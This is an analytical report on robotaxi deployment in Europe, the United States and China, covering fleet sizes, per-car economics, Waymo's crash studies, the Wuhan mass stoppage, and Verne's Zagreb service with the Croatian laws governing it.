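Volkswagen argues that being able to supply thousands of cars matters more than having a few early ones. An EU type approval would be valid in every member state. A factory that already builds ordinary vans can build self-driving ones on the same line, and transport companies have depots, staff and a reason to buy them. Blanco (2025), in *MOIA's L4 ID. Buzz AVs starting service next year*, reports a related argument from Dan Galves of Mobileye. The ID. Buzz is one of four programmes that Mobileye is developing with Volkswagen, and they can share costs because they all use the same core technology and chip.

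This is plausible for the vehicle. A van with backup brakes and steering from the factory should be easier to approve and repair in large numbers than a converted test car. But Pony.ai had 1,700 robotaxis by June 2026, according to Tuoi Tre News. That is more than three times the number of vans Volkswagen hoped to build that year. Chinese developers also buy their cars from large factories. If Pony.ai or Momenta obtained EU approval, Volkswagen would lose much of its advantage.

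The targets are hard to reconcile with current law. Auto Trader's *Everything we know about the Volkswagen ID Buzz autonomous driving* forecasts 100,000 of the vans on the road by 2033. The EU allows 1,500 new registrations a year for each type, so Volkswagen could register 10,500 there from 2027 to 2033. The rest would have to go outside the EU, unless the Commission lifted the limit or the vans counted as several types. The consultancy BCG expects only 120,000 robotaxis of all makes in Europe by 2035, according to AFP.

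Since June 2024, MOIA has lobbied to change German rules that it believes hold back larger ride-pooling fleets, according to Lobbyregister's *Anpassung der Gesetzgebung zum autonomen Fahren für die Skalierung von autonomen Ridepooling* (2024).

Demand is the other uncertainty. Transport companies want self-driving vans partly to serve places where buses run nearly empty or drivers are scarce. Those places bring in little fare revenue, so the number of vans would depend on public budgets. Thomas Matagne, founder of the French ridesharing company Ecov, told AFP the choice was between the market and public investment "in the general interest". Volkswagen's plan works best if governments invest, which they may not do quickly. Hamburg's transport authority announced in 2023 that the city would have up to 10,000 autonomous vehicles by 2030. It now expects a few hundred, according to a report in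 *Die Welt* that trend.at cites.

Hamburg, MOIA's best-established customer, has also begun to consider MOIA's competitors. Nahverkehr Hamburg's *Treffen mit Robotaxi-Anbietern* reported that the authority, after years of relying mainly on its own shuttles, had invited eight outside robotaxi providers to talks on 4 November about who may run driverless taxis in the city and on what conditions. At the time, MOIA had not yet carried members of the public there without an operator.

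## Robotaxi services in the United States and China

Waymo added at least 1,000 cars to its American fleet between February and October 2026, and Pony.ai added about as many between June and September, mostly in China. By comparison, the Zagreb and Hamburg services had about ten cars each.

| | Early 2026 | Latest date | Paid rides per week | Driving seat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | About ten US metropolitan areas, 3,000 cars | 15 areas, 4,000–4,500 cars (October) | More than 400,000 in February; 357,000 in California alone in September | Empty |
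| Tesla Robotaxi | Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area | No reliable figure | No published figure | Empty in Austin; a driver in the Bay Area |
| Apollo Go (Baidu) | 27 cities, including test sites (May) | 30 cities (October) | More than 350,000 at the March peak; no later figure | Empty on the rides counted |
| Pony.ai | Four large Chinese cities, more than 1,100 cars | 2,768 cars (September) | No published total | Empty in its main Chinese services |
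| WeRide | Just over 1,000 cars | More than 1,800 cars (July) | No published total | Empty in some cities |

Waymo's lead is the easiest to document. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that the company opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa at the start of September, gradually admitting people from a list of tens of thousands. The October figures come from *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026). Late that month, Waymo was adding nearly 250 square miles (650 km²) of coverage in five areas within a week, according to *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026). That is about seven times the Zagreb service area.

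Tesla opened its Robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat, and in January 2026 it began giving some rides without one. In the Bay Area a person sits at the wheel, so those rides provide little evidence about driverless operation. Tesla's main advantage is its factories, which built more than 1.6 million cars in 2025. If its software can drive unsupervised, the company could deploy a large robotaxi fleet in a city faster than anyone else. But it doesn't appear to publish the ride and fleet figures that would show how close it is to doing so.

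Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese internet company Baidu, provides fewer rides than Waymo in a typical week. Baidu (2026) reported 3.2 million driverless rides in the first quarter, an average of about 250,000 a week, compared with 400,000 in a normal week for Waymo. Apollo Go's best week had 350,000. Baidu's count of cities in its "footprint" also seems to include places such as London, where it only tests.

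WeRide counts more than 60 cities in 13 countries across its whole business, not just robotaxis. The Chinese company earned 45.7% of its third-quarter revenue abroad, according to 东方财富网's *Robotaxi双子星三季报* (2026), and still lost money, as did Pony.ai.

### Rides per car per day

Most of a robotaxi's costs are the same whether it gives five rides a day or twenty-five. The car loses value, the insurer charges its premium, and somebody has to clean the seats and staff the operations centre. If these costs come to €60 a day, each ride must contribute €12 when the car gives five rides, but only €2.40 when it gives twenty-five. A service whose cars are mostly idle therefore can't cover its costs at any fare that passengers would accept.

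In February 2026, Waymo's 3,000 cars gave about 57,000 rides a day, or 19 each. Companies must report their California rides to the state, so a later estimate is possible there. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, counted 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, about 51,000 a day. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat*, cites a Bloomberg estimate that Waymo had more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco and more than 900 in Los Angeles at the start of that month. These figures give at most about 24 rides per car per day, because both fleet figures are minimums.

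Pony.ai reports similar numbers, with 23 rides per car a day in Guangzhou in November 2025 and 25 on its record day in Shenzhen. In Zagreb, ten cars completed a little over 5,000 rides in six months, or fewer than three per car a day.

Baidu doesn't publish enough data to calculate a rate, but its ride count helps to check reports of its fleet size. In April Bloomberg wrote that Apollo Go had "hundreds of vehicles". At the March peak of 50,000 rides a day, even 900 cars would have needed to complete more than 55 rides each per day. At 25 rides per car, Baidu would have needed about 2,000 cars, so the fleet was almost certainly larger than Bloomberg suggested. Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) put more than 1,000 of the cars in Wuhan alone.

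A robotaxi company can also provide many rides while wasting many miles driving empty. In the third quarter Waymo's cars in California drove 33.3 million miles, 47.9% of them with no passenger, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter. The average passenger travelled 4.25 miles, and the car drove almost four more miles empty for each ride. Waymo pays for tyres, electricity and remote help on those empty miles but earns no fares from them. Hubbard suggests that Waymo added cars faster than customers, was positioning them for new areas, or had not yet recovered from a pause of more than two months in its motorway driving. The data don't show which explanation is correct.

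California's data also shows how often Waymo's remote staff step in, a figure the company would not give Senator Markey. Waymo reported 161,824 stops with remote assistance in the state in the third quarter, or about four for every 100 rides. The number of stops rose with the miles driven, including those without passengers, rather than with the number of passengers.

### How Pony.ai breaks even on a car

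Pony.ai says its seventh-generation cars broke even in Guangzhou in November 2025 and in Shenzhen in February 2026. When the company announced the Guangzhou result, it reported net revenue of 299 yuan (about €36) per car per day. At 23 rides a day, that is 13 yuan (roughly €1.60) per ride.

The costs are depreciation of the car and its driving system, charging, maintenance, remote assistance, insurance and ground staff, according to 虎嗅网's *小马智行* (2026). Together, they could total no more than €36 a day.

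This is tight but believable. If a car costs 230,000 yuan, the upper limit of Pony.ai's forecast for 2027, and drives 250 km a day over the system's design life of 600,000 km, depreciation is about 96 yuan a day. That is a third of the revenue, which leaves about 200 yuan a day for all other costs. The cars in Guangzhou in 2025 probably cost more, so the real margin was thinner.

Insurance is one of the costs that have since fallen. Pony AI says in its third-quarter results, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), that the premium for one of these cars is now about 40% of that for a taxi with a driver, down from about 50% in 2025.

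Pony.ai's staffing level is less clear. Tiancheng Lou, its chief technology officer, says 100 cars need only three people for daily operation. If he means three people on duty at any moment, the ratio is close to that of Waymo, which had 2.3 remote staff on duty per 100 cars in February. If he means three employees in total, working ordinary shifts, fewer than one would be on duty on average. 虎嗅网 notes that the company has not said whether the three include remote assistance or engineering support.

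The calculation leaves out the costs of research, headquarters, launches in new cities and expansion abroad, which are much larger than what the cars earn. In the third quarter of 2026, Pony.ai made a gross profit of $7.9 million and had operating expenses of $76.6 million, for an operating loss of $68.7 million.

On the record day in Shenzhen, a car brought in about $56, some $14 more than the roughly $42 a day at which a car broke even in Guangzhou. If every new car earned that difference every day, Pony.ai would need more than 50,000 extra cars to cover its loss. It was aiming for 3,500 cars by the end of the year. This comparison mixes two cities and relies on one exceptionally good day, and Pony.ai also earns money from trucks and licences, but a somewhat larger fleet clearly won't be enough to cover the loss.

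(The company's net loss more than doubled to 914 million yuan in the same quarter. 每经网's *小马智行三季度Robotaxi收入占比首度逼近四成，经营杠杆效应逐步显现* (2026) attributes this mainly to changes in the value of securities it holds, so the operating loss is a better guide to the business.)

Pony.ai expects partners to close much of the gap by buying the cars and paying to use the software. So far, much of the growth has come from car sales. Product revenue, driven mainly by robotaxi deliveries to partners, rose 124.5% in the first nine months, while service revenue rose 66%. Unlike a one-time car sale, licence fees and revenue shares bring in money for years, but only if the partner finds enough passengers to keep running the cars and order more.

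The order book is also less firm than it may appear. 每经网 reported that Pony.ai, Uber and other partners had committed to deploying more than 4,000 robotaxis, but according to Pony.ai's filing, the agreements for these cars are still under negotiation.

### The same sum in Europe

European fares would help operators a great deal, since one €10 ride brings in as much as six rides in Guangzhou. But wages, the price of the car and the number of partners sharing the fare all make a European service less profitable.

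The table below uses invented costs for a fleet operator in Verne's position. The fleet operator spends €60 per car per day before paying for remote help, including €25 for a €60,000 car that lasts 2,400 days. A remote worker or safety operator costs €30 an hour, and the service runs 20 hours a day. After Uber and Pony.ai take their shares, the fleet operator keeps 56% of the fare, as in the earlier fare-split example.

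| Staffing and fare | Daily cost per car | Operator keeps per ride | Rides needed per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One remote worker for 33 cars, €10 | €78 | €5.60 | 14 |
| One remote worker for 10 cars, €10 | €120 | €5.60 | 22 |
| One remote worker for 3 cars, €10 | €260 | €5.60 | 47 |
| A safety operator in every car, €10 | €660 | €5.60 | 118 |
| One remote worker for 33 cars, €1.99 | €78 | €1.11 | About 70 |

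Waymo and Pony.ai manage between 19 and 25 rides a day, so a business could be viable only under the conditions in the top two rows. Staffing matters more than the price of the car. Doubling that price would add €25 a day, or between four and five rides, while going from 33 cars per remote worker to three would add 33 rides.

This ratio matters less in China, where wages are lower. At €5 an hour, one worker for ten cars would cost €10 per car per day instead of €60. A service could therefore break even in Guangzhou with software that needs too much human help to break even in Munich. European permits that require one supervisor for every few cars may also make a service unprofitable, even when the driving is good enough.

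The table assumes full demand at €10 a ride, which is far from certain. In a city with cheap trams, fewer people may want a taxi at a normal fare than at a promotional one.

### Waymo's crash studies

Waymo has published the most detailed evidence on driverless safety. The main study, by Waymo researcher Kristofer Kusano and colleagues, appeared in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. It covers 56.7 million miles (91 million km) that Waymo's cars drove without anyone at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin through January 2025.

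The researchers took Waymo's crash data from the reports that companies must send to federal regulators. They compared these crashes with those of human-driven cars, matching the type of vehicle, the type of road and the location, because a national rate would include rural roads and motorways where Waymo hardly drove. They also adjusted the human figures upwards because people often don't report minor crashes to the police.

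They found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists and 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions. Crashes with a suspected serious injury or a death were 85% less frequent, but that result is based on only a handful of Waymo crashes and has a wide margin of error. No type of crash was significantly more common for Waymo than for human drivers.

In a second study in 2024, Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re used insurance claims instead. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had nine claims for property damage and two for bodily injury. Human drivers would have had about 78 and 26 over the same distance, based on a comparison group of more than 500,000 claims. Insurers have to decide who is liable before they pay, so this study comes closer to measuring fault. The Kusano study counts a crash even when another driver hit a stationary Waymo car, which makes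 its low rates more impressive.

Waymo employees helped write both studies and the company supplied the mileage, so neither is independent. But outsiders can download the federal crash reports and check the number of crashes. Journalists who read the descriptions of Waymo's most serious crashes found that other drivers had caused most of them.

Independent researchers' main reservation concerns deaths. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, has long argued that robotaxis have not driven far enough to show whether they kill fewer people than human drivers do. American drivers are involved in roughly one death per 80 million miles, so even average drivers might well have had none in the 56.7 million miles covered by the main study. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated in 2016 that a fleet would have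 to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher than that of human drivers.

Another limitation is that the study compares Waymo with average drivers, a less demanding benchmark than Britain's "careful and competent" standard. With reductions of more than 80%, Waymo may well meet that standard on the streets studied, but the study doesn't test this. It also doesn't cover motorways, where Waymo began offering rides to the public only in November 2025.

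The newest figures are encouraging but harder to interpret. Hubbard reports 201 collisions in California in the third quarter of 2026, down from 291 in the second, even though the cars drove 18% further. The rate of 6.0 per million miles includes any contact, however slight. Human drivers do not report every scraped bumper, so there is no good comparable figure for them.

Nothing similar is available for the Chinese services. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, told a business summit in November that robotaxis had a safety record about ten times better than human drivers, according to 凤凰网's *李彦宏：自动驾驶安全性约为人类司机10倍* (2026). The article gives no method or comparison group. Pony.ai's falling insurance premiums are better evidence, since an insurer loses money if it underestimates the risk. But premiums also reflect competition among insurers and the size of the customer, and outsiders can't check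 the insurance claims behind them. Zagreb therefore chose a system with far less public safety evidence than Waymo's.

### When many cars stop at once

More than 100 Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in the streets of Wuhan, starting at 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026. Some were on elevated roads with traffic passing on both sides. Police reported no injuries and suspected a system failure. They said the doors could be opened, but some passengers were afraid to step into the traffic, according to GDN Online.

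A few passengers waited nearly two hours. Insurance Journal's *Baidu Robotaxis Freeze Mid-Ride in Wuhan, Trap Passengers* (2026) describes a 26-year-old who needed more than a dozen calls over 30 minutes to reach customer service. He was told to stay in the car. After an hour he called the police, who found somebody to drive the car to a safe place.

Stopping is sensible when one car has a fault, but when a shared fault stops a hundred cars, they block the roads that rescuers need, and all the passengers call the same support line. Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, suggests that such failures may be harder for operators to handle than individual crashes.

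Waymo had a similar experience in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut switched off traffic lights across the city. Its cars could treat a dark junction as one where everybody stops and takes turns, but they often sent a request to remote staff to confirm this first. The requests backed up, and cars blocked roads while they waited. Gioino (2026), in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*, puts Waymo's San Francisco fleet at 800 to 1,000 cars. Mary Ellen Carroll, head of the city's emergency department, complained that police and firefighters were becoming "default roadside assistance" because they had to move the cars. Waymo has since changed the software.

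This exposes a weakness in the staffing ratios that make a robotaxi profitable. One remote worker for 40 cars is enough if requests arrive at random. But if 1,000 cars request help within a few minutes and each request takes one minute, 25 workers need 40 minutes to answer them all. Extra staff hired for such days would have little to do for most of the year.

The two countries responded differently. Baidu stopped its Wuhan service the next day. In April, three Chinese government agencies told officials from cities with robotaxis to review safety and halted new permits nationwide, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). Companies couldn't add cars, start tests or enter new cities, although Pony.ai and WeRide kept their existing services running. The authorities had already frozen approvals for several months in late 2024, after protests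 in Wuhan over taxi drivers' jobs.

China gradually resumed issuing permits after the review ended in late June, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). One of the first went to Momenta for trials in Shenzhen. Apollo Go was available again in three districts of Wuhan by 3 August, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026).

Baidu lost many rides because of the interruption. Its total passed 22 million by April and, according to Quartr's *Baidu (BIDU) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026), 23 million by August. Allowing for rounding, Apollo Go gave at most two million rides in about four months, compared with around four million at its earlier pace. Baidu (2026) left the quarterly ride count out of its August results. Its November results gave kilometres driven but no ride total, according to 杨's *百度Q3财报* (2026).

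American regulators mostly acted on one company and one fault at a time. In May 2025 Waymo recalled about 1,200 cars that could hit gates and chains, and in December more than 3,000 that could drive past stopped school buses. Both recalls were software updates and didn't require a workshop visit. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, and federal investigators opened another case. Waymo also paused service in four cities after cars repeatedly drove into floodwater, according to a headline on the aggregator Feedbagel's page *China halts new robotaxi licenses after Baidu's autonomous vehicles cause traffic chaos*.

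Tesla's record is harder to assess because there is no reliable mileage from which to calculate a crash rate and compare it with Waymo's. Gioino lists crashes in Austin in a single month in which Tesla's robotaxis hit trees, poles, buses and trucks, and reversed into a fixed object. Several such crashes in a month look bad for a small fleet compared with Waymo. In 2025 Tesla also had the descriptions of its crashes redacted in the public federal database, so readers could not tell who was at fault.

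China's freeze was the stronger measure because it limited every company until the review ended. But by late July neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed what caused the Wuhan failure, so a European city considering a Chinese system can learn more from Waymo's mistakes than from Baidu's.

### Why these markets moved first

In 2009, Google began the project that became Waymo, and since 2020 the public in Phoenix has been able to ride in its cars without a safety operator. Pony.ai launched its first passenger trial in Guangzhou in 2018. Companies in both countries had years of public-road experience before Verne presented its first car.

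Waymo raised $16 billion from investors in February 2026 and borrowed another $5 billion in September. It reportedly aims to have 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). Baidu had the equivalent of $41.7 billion in cash and investments in June. Verne had raised a little over €150 million in private money by October.

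General Motors spent more than $10 billion on its robotaxi company Cruise. Cruise lost its California permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in 2023, and General Motors closed the service a year later. Pony.ai's chief executive told staff in 2022 that the first goal was to "stay alive", and the company relied on revenue from self-driving trucks for several years. Trucks brought in $40.4 million in 2024, compared with $7.3 million from robotaxis.

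ChinaTechNews.com's *Chinas Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* (2026) notes that development remains expensive even for companies that leave the cars to partners. Europe has the wealth, but few European investors have been willing to lose this much for this long. Volkswagen gave up on Argo after a few years and turned to a supplier.

Permit rules vary within both the United States and China, more than Europeans often assume. The United States has no federal law on self-driving safety. Bills failed in 2017 and 2021, and another was still a draft in May 2026. Chinese cities issue their own permits. But one permit in either country can open a larger market than in Europe. In August 2026 a single California regulator approved Waymo's expansion across 18 counties, in a state with ten times as many people as Croatia. Pony.ai's connected service area in Guangzhou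 covers more than 1,000 square kilometres, about eleven times that of the Zagreb service, in a city with more than four times Croatia's population.

Europe has cities large enough for a profitable fleet, fares that attract Chinese companies and, since 2022, a way to approve the cars. It mainly lacks operating permits that are valid across borders and a home-grown developer with years of driverless service. The EU's limit on registrations could become another obstacle. Waymo plans to add 12,000 cars in 2027, eight times what the EU allows for one type of vehicle in a year.

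## The Zagreb service from April to December 2026

Verne opened its Zagreb service to paying passengers on 8 April 2026, thirteen days after it announced the partnership with Uber and Pony.ai. In September its cars began carrying a few invited passengers with nobody in the driver's seat, but by early December the public still could not book such a ride. One reason was that Zagreb had not yet decided where driverless cars may go, which Croatian law leaves to the city.

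### A €1.99 ride with an operator

The service ran every day from 7:00 to 21:00, according to Pony.ai's release, *Pony.ai Advances Global Deployment with Launch of Europe's First Commercial Robotaxi Service* (2026). It covered about 90 square kilometres of the wider city centre, including the airport. Verne had ten cars, each with a trained operator on board, and charged €1.99 a ride.

These hours left out the late evening, when trams run less often and many people want a taxi. The release gives no reason, but a fourteen-hour day is easy to staff because two operators can cover it in seven-hour shifts.

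"We said we would launch in Zagreb in 2026. Today, we did," said Marko Pejković, Verne's chief executive. Verne met the date it had set in 2024 but did not launch with the car it had promised.

The release also said that the public could now book rides, but Verne still chose whom to admit. In the early weeks, more than nine in ten people who had joined its waiting list were still waiting.

*Verne Launches Europe’s First Commercial Robotaxi Service* (ICTbusiness, 2026) reports that Verne would remove the operators once the authorities approved and the service met the required standards of safety and reliability. By Verne's own account, then, regulation was not the only reason for keeping operators in the cars, because the service still had to show that it met those standards.

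Total Croatia News reported that the first passengers praised the rides. They were not a typical sample, because they had joined the list early and were paying less than a normal taxi fare. They also had a trained person at the wheel, so their praise is better evidence of comfort and curiosity than of whether they would trust a car with nobody in the driver's seat.

### Rides in Uber's app

Uber added the Zagreb cars to its app on 19 August, four months after Verne opened the service through its own app. Net.hr's *Revolucija na zagrebačkim ulicama* (2026) reported that a licensed operator would supervise each ride at first.

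Uber passengers in Zagreb ordered an ordinary ride and might get a robotaxi, a method Uber later used in Munich. This made access easier, because passengers no longer had to get through Verne's waiting list. But they could not insist on a robotaxi, and with so few in the city, most Uber customers must have got a human driver. Verne's app was still the surer way to get a robotaxi.

The Next Web noted that the companies did not disclose at the Uber launch how many cars were running. The figure of ten is from the spring and may have been out of date by the autumn.

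Uber also said it expected robotaxis and human drivers to coexist for the foreseeable future. It had good reason to reassure its drivers, who still provided nearly all of its rides in Zagreb and could take their cars to a competitor.

### About 27 rides a day

On 13 October, 188 days after the service opened, the news agency Hina reported that Verne had completed more than 5,000 rides since April. The whole fleet therefore averaged about 27 rides a day, compared with 23 for a single Pony.ai car in Guangzhou.

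| | 8 April to 13 October |
|---|---|
| Rides per day, whole fleet | About 27 |
| Rides per car per day, with ten cars | 2.7 |
| Average time from one ride to the next, per car | About 5 hours |
| Total fares, at €1.99 a ride | About €10,000 |
| Operator hours, if all ten cars were out for all 14 hours | About 26,000 |

Even at €10 an hour, those operators would have cost about €260,000, or 26 times the fares. The Zagreb service was commercial in its first six months in that passengers paid, but their fares could not plausibly have covered this cost, even if Verne saved part of it by keeping some cars in the depot.

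The figures are much weaker evidence of demand. Verne decided how many people could use its app, and a service that turns away most of its customers will record few rides however popular it is. But the low fare increased the number of rides, since some passengers would not have paid €10 for the same trip.

The average of 27 rides a day also doesn't show whether ridership grew. The fleet could have given ten rides a day in April and sixty in October, which would be far more encouraging than a constant 27. Verne has not published monthly figures, waiting times or the number of requests it could not meet.

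Verne also had little reason to seek more rides. Each one brought in €1.99, which did little to offset the cost of the operator. An empty trip could be as useful for testing as a paid one if it covered the streets Verne needed to test. The low ride total may therefore reflect Verne's choices more than passengers' choices.

The 5,000 rides also cannot show that the cars are safe. If the average ride was 10 km, the cars drove about 50,000 km with passengers. A motorist who drives 12,000 km a year covers that distance in about four years, and most motorists go that long without injuring anyone. The operators may also have prevented crashes that the system would have caused, which makes the record harder to interpret.

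Neither Verne nor Pony.ai appears to have published how often the operators took over, or any crash figures for Zagreb.

### The airport route, 10 September

On 10 September Verne and Pony.ai began test rides without an operator between the Buzin business district and Zagreb airport. *Zagrebom od danas voze taksiji bez ikoga za volanom* (Matanović, 2026) reported that the route was 22 km long and that Verne's staff were watching the cars remotely. Passengers could not book these rides in either app, and only people the company had invited could take one.

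Verne has its offices in Buzin, only about 6 km from the airport in a straight line, so the 22 km probably cover both directions. The route suits a first test well because staff can reach a stranded car quickly and the cars avoid the city centre and its trams. For the same reasons, success there is little evidence of how the system would manage alone in a narrow central street with a tram behind it.

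Matanović wrote that the law had required an operator until September. But Croatia's traffic law has provided for driverless cars since late 2024, so the September change was more likely a permission for this route. The companies planned to extend the tests over the following months to the whole area of the paid service.

A reporter and a photographer from Hina took a demonstration ride on the route in October. The reporter, Mrazović, found the ride flawless. The car followed the signs, handled junctions and pedestrian crossings, and did not brake suddenly. Verne had removed the front passenger seat to make more room and added a large screen that shows the route. The car did not start moving until the doors were closed and the seatbelt was fastened.

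A witness from outside the company is useful, but one smooth ride is weak evidence of safety. Verne chose the route and had been driving it without an operator for a month. Even if the car made a dangerous mistake once in every thousand such rides, a reporter taking one ride would almost certainly not see it.

The cars had a speed limit of 80 km/h, although Verne said they could reach 130. Filip Cindrić, its director of operations, said the company had put every sign, pedestrian crossing, cycle path and tram track into the system.

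### Thirty cars in 2027

In October Verne said it would first extend the driverless routes to more than 100 km across Zagreb, for its own employees only. It planned to open driverless rides to everyone in the city in 2027, with 30 cars.

| | Paid service, April 2026 | Driverless tests, September 2026 | Driverless service, planned for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can ride? | People admitted from a waiting list | Invited passengers | Everyone |
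| Is someone in the driving seat? | Yes | No | No |
| Where? | About 90 km² | One 22 km route | Zagreb |
| How many cars? | Ten | No published figure | 30 |

The 100 km of driverless routes would cover about a twentieth of the roads in the paid service area if Zagreb's streets were as dense as those in Oslo's trial area. Oslo's area has about 500 km of road in 22 square kilometres, so at the same density Zagreb's 90 square kilometres would contain about 2,000 km. The driverless cars could follow fixed routes between chosen stops but could not yet pick up a passenger at any address.

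Employees are convenient passengers for this stage because they know what to do when a car stops unexpectedly and are unlikely to post a video of it. But they travel mostly to and from work, so Verne will learn less from them about late-night passengers, heavy luggage or people who cannot find the car.

A fleet of 30 cars would still be small. At the current 2.7 rides per car per day, it would provide about 80 rides a day. A European operator might need 14 rides per car per day to break even, or about 420 for the whole fleet, based on the costs assumed earlier for a service with few remote staff and a €10 fare.

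### What Croatian law requires

At the end of 2024, Croatia amended its laws on commercial road transport and traffic safety to allow driverless passenger services.

*Konačni prijedlog zakona o izmjenama i dopunama Zakona o prijevozu* (Vlada Republike Hrvatske, 2024), the government's final bill to amend the transport law, creates a special licence for carrying passengers in fully automated vehicles. The transport ministry grants the licence. An applicant must be a company based in Croatia, own at least one such vehicle and show that it has the necessary technical approval. The ministry also tests the service with a sample car on real roads. The amended law has applied since 5 December 2024, according to the consolidated text in *Zakon o prijevozu u cestovnom prometu* (Narodne novine, 2018).

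Before the ministry can grant the licence, the applicant also needs the approval of the local authority, in this case Zagreb. The bill amending the traffic law, Vlada Republike Hrvatske's *Konačni prijedlog zakona o izmjenama i dopunama Zakona o sigurnosti prometa* (2024), adds the operating area of fully automated vehicles to the traffic matters in Article 5, which gives cities the basis for approving such an area. A city therefore has to decide where the cars may drive before it can approve a company to run them.

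Zagreb had made no such decision by early December 2026, so Verne can hardly have held the special licence. Its paid rides must have had another legal basis, presumably as ordinary taxi rides, because a licensed person sat at the wheel and could act as the driver. The driverless tests did not need a full licence. According to the government's notes on the traffic bill, companies may test on roads within an area approved by whoever manages those roads.

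The traffic law also answers some of the questions that the three companies left open in March.

Remote staff must be in Croatia while they work, so Pony.ai can't supervise the Zagreb cars from Guangzhou. They also need a driving licence and a special qualification. The law does not let them drive the car remotely, but they can confirm a manoeuvre that the stationary car proposes or tell the system to bring the car to a safe stop. After such a stop, they can have the system move the car out of the way at no more than 6 km/h.

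The car's owner, which in Zagreb is Verne, is responsible for traffic offences unless somebody else caused them or tampered with the car. If an Arcfox drove through a red light because of an error in Pony.ai's software, Verne would be fined unless it could show that another person was to blame. Verne could then try to recover the money from Pony.ai under their contract. This rule covers only offences under the traffic law, not compensation after a crash.

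The bill requires cameras to record the car's journey, but the owner may store the footage only when a crash or similar event triggers the car's event recorder. The owner must then keep the footage for 90 days and log everyone who views it. People with access may use it only to establish what happened. If this rule covers the recordings that developers use to improve their software, Pony.ai could study a crash in Zagreb but could not add the footage to its training data. The bill does not make clear whether the rule also covers the separate data from the driving sensors.

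The interior ministry can ban a type of automated vehicle after an incident that seriously endangers safety, until the owner or maker has corrected the fault. The company cannot appeal the ban, but it can challenge it in court. Verne uses only one type of car, so a ban on that type would stop its whole service.

Neither bill sets how many cars each remote worker may look after, which is the most important number for the economics. The owner must provide enough operators for its fleet, on board or working remotely, and the transport minister decides the required number by regulation.

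### The city's draft

Zagreb's proposal became public in late November. On 25 November, Večernji.hr published *Stižu nova pravila za robotaksije u Zagrebu!*, promising in the headline to show where robotaxis would and would not be able to drive. On 3 December, Antunović (2026) wrote in *Tomašević priprema grad za Rimčeve robotaksije, otvara im gotovo sve ulice!* that the city was opening almost all of its streets to robotaxis and was not proposing to restrict them to particular roads or districts.

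The draft's wording largely explains the difference. As quoted in tportal's *Zagreb mijenja pravila za Rimčeve robotaksije* (2026), it would let fully automated vehicles use the city's public traffic areas wherever motor vehicles are allowed, without listing permitted streets. Like other cars, robotaxis would have to stay out of pedestrian zones and other places closed to motor traffic.

The city's draft would add one point and one article to its general traffic decision. The draft sets no maximum number of cars and no starting date. It would apply to every company, so a competitor of Verne such as WeRide or Waymo could also use the rule.

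There are arguments for being so generous. If the city listed permitted streets, the council would have to vote again whenever Verne wanted to expand, and councillors are not well placed to judge which junctions a driving system can handle. The ministry has to test the service and can set a smaller area in the licence. But the city would give up its easiest way to keep driverless cars off a narrow street full of trams, or to start with twenty cars and see how they behave. A large fleet can cause a lot of trouble when many cars stop at once, as San Francisco's emergency services found.

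The draft was still a proposal on 3 December. Changes to the traffic decision need a vote by the City Assembly, as an earlier amendment shows (Grad Zagreb's *Odluka o izmjenama i dopunama Odluke o uređenju prometa* (2024)). Even after a vote, Verne would need the city's approval for its own service, a successful test by the ministry, and the licence.

Serving the airport may require a further permission because it lies in Velika Gorica, a separate town whose roads Zagreb cannot open. Under the traffic bill, a car that leaves its approved area also needs the transport ministry's approval. Verne could presumably obtain that approval, or Velika Gorica could pass its own rule. Without either, the airport route, where Verne first drove without an operator, would be among the last on which it could sell rides.

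### Taxi drivers

Zagreb's taxi drivers have lost very little work to Verne so far. Its twenty-seven rides a day are perhaps as many as two busy drivers can do. A driverless fleet of several hundred cars could take much more of their work, and Wuhan's taxi drivers protested before Baidu's fleet there reached a thousand cars.

The transport law could cause friction sooner. It lets robotaxis drive in public transport lanes and pick up passengers at taxi ranks and bus stops. A rank with room for four taxis is not much use to their drivers if two robotaxis are waiting in it for passengers who have not come out yet. (The law allows them to stop there only while passengers get in or out, which may be hard to enforce.)

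In June 2026 the government had also proposed stricter rules for ordinary taxis (Vlada Republike Hrvatske, *Prijedlog zakona o izmjenama i dopunama Zakona o prijevozu*, 2026). Companies would need a local permit for every car, and passengers who book by app would have to be shown the planned route and the maximum price before getting in. The government wanted to stop uncontrolled price rises. Robotaxi passengers already have the same right to see the price and route under the 2024 law.

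### Was Verne first?

Verne called its April service Europe's first commercial robotaxi service. Earlier, from 2023 to early 2025, Stagecoach charged ordinary fares on self-driving buses between Edinburgh and Fife, with a safety driver at the wheel. Those buses were not robotaxis because they followed a fixed route and timetable.

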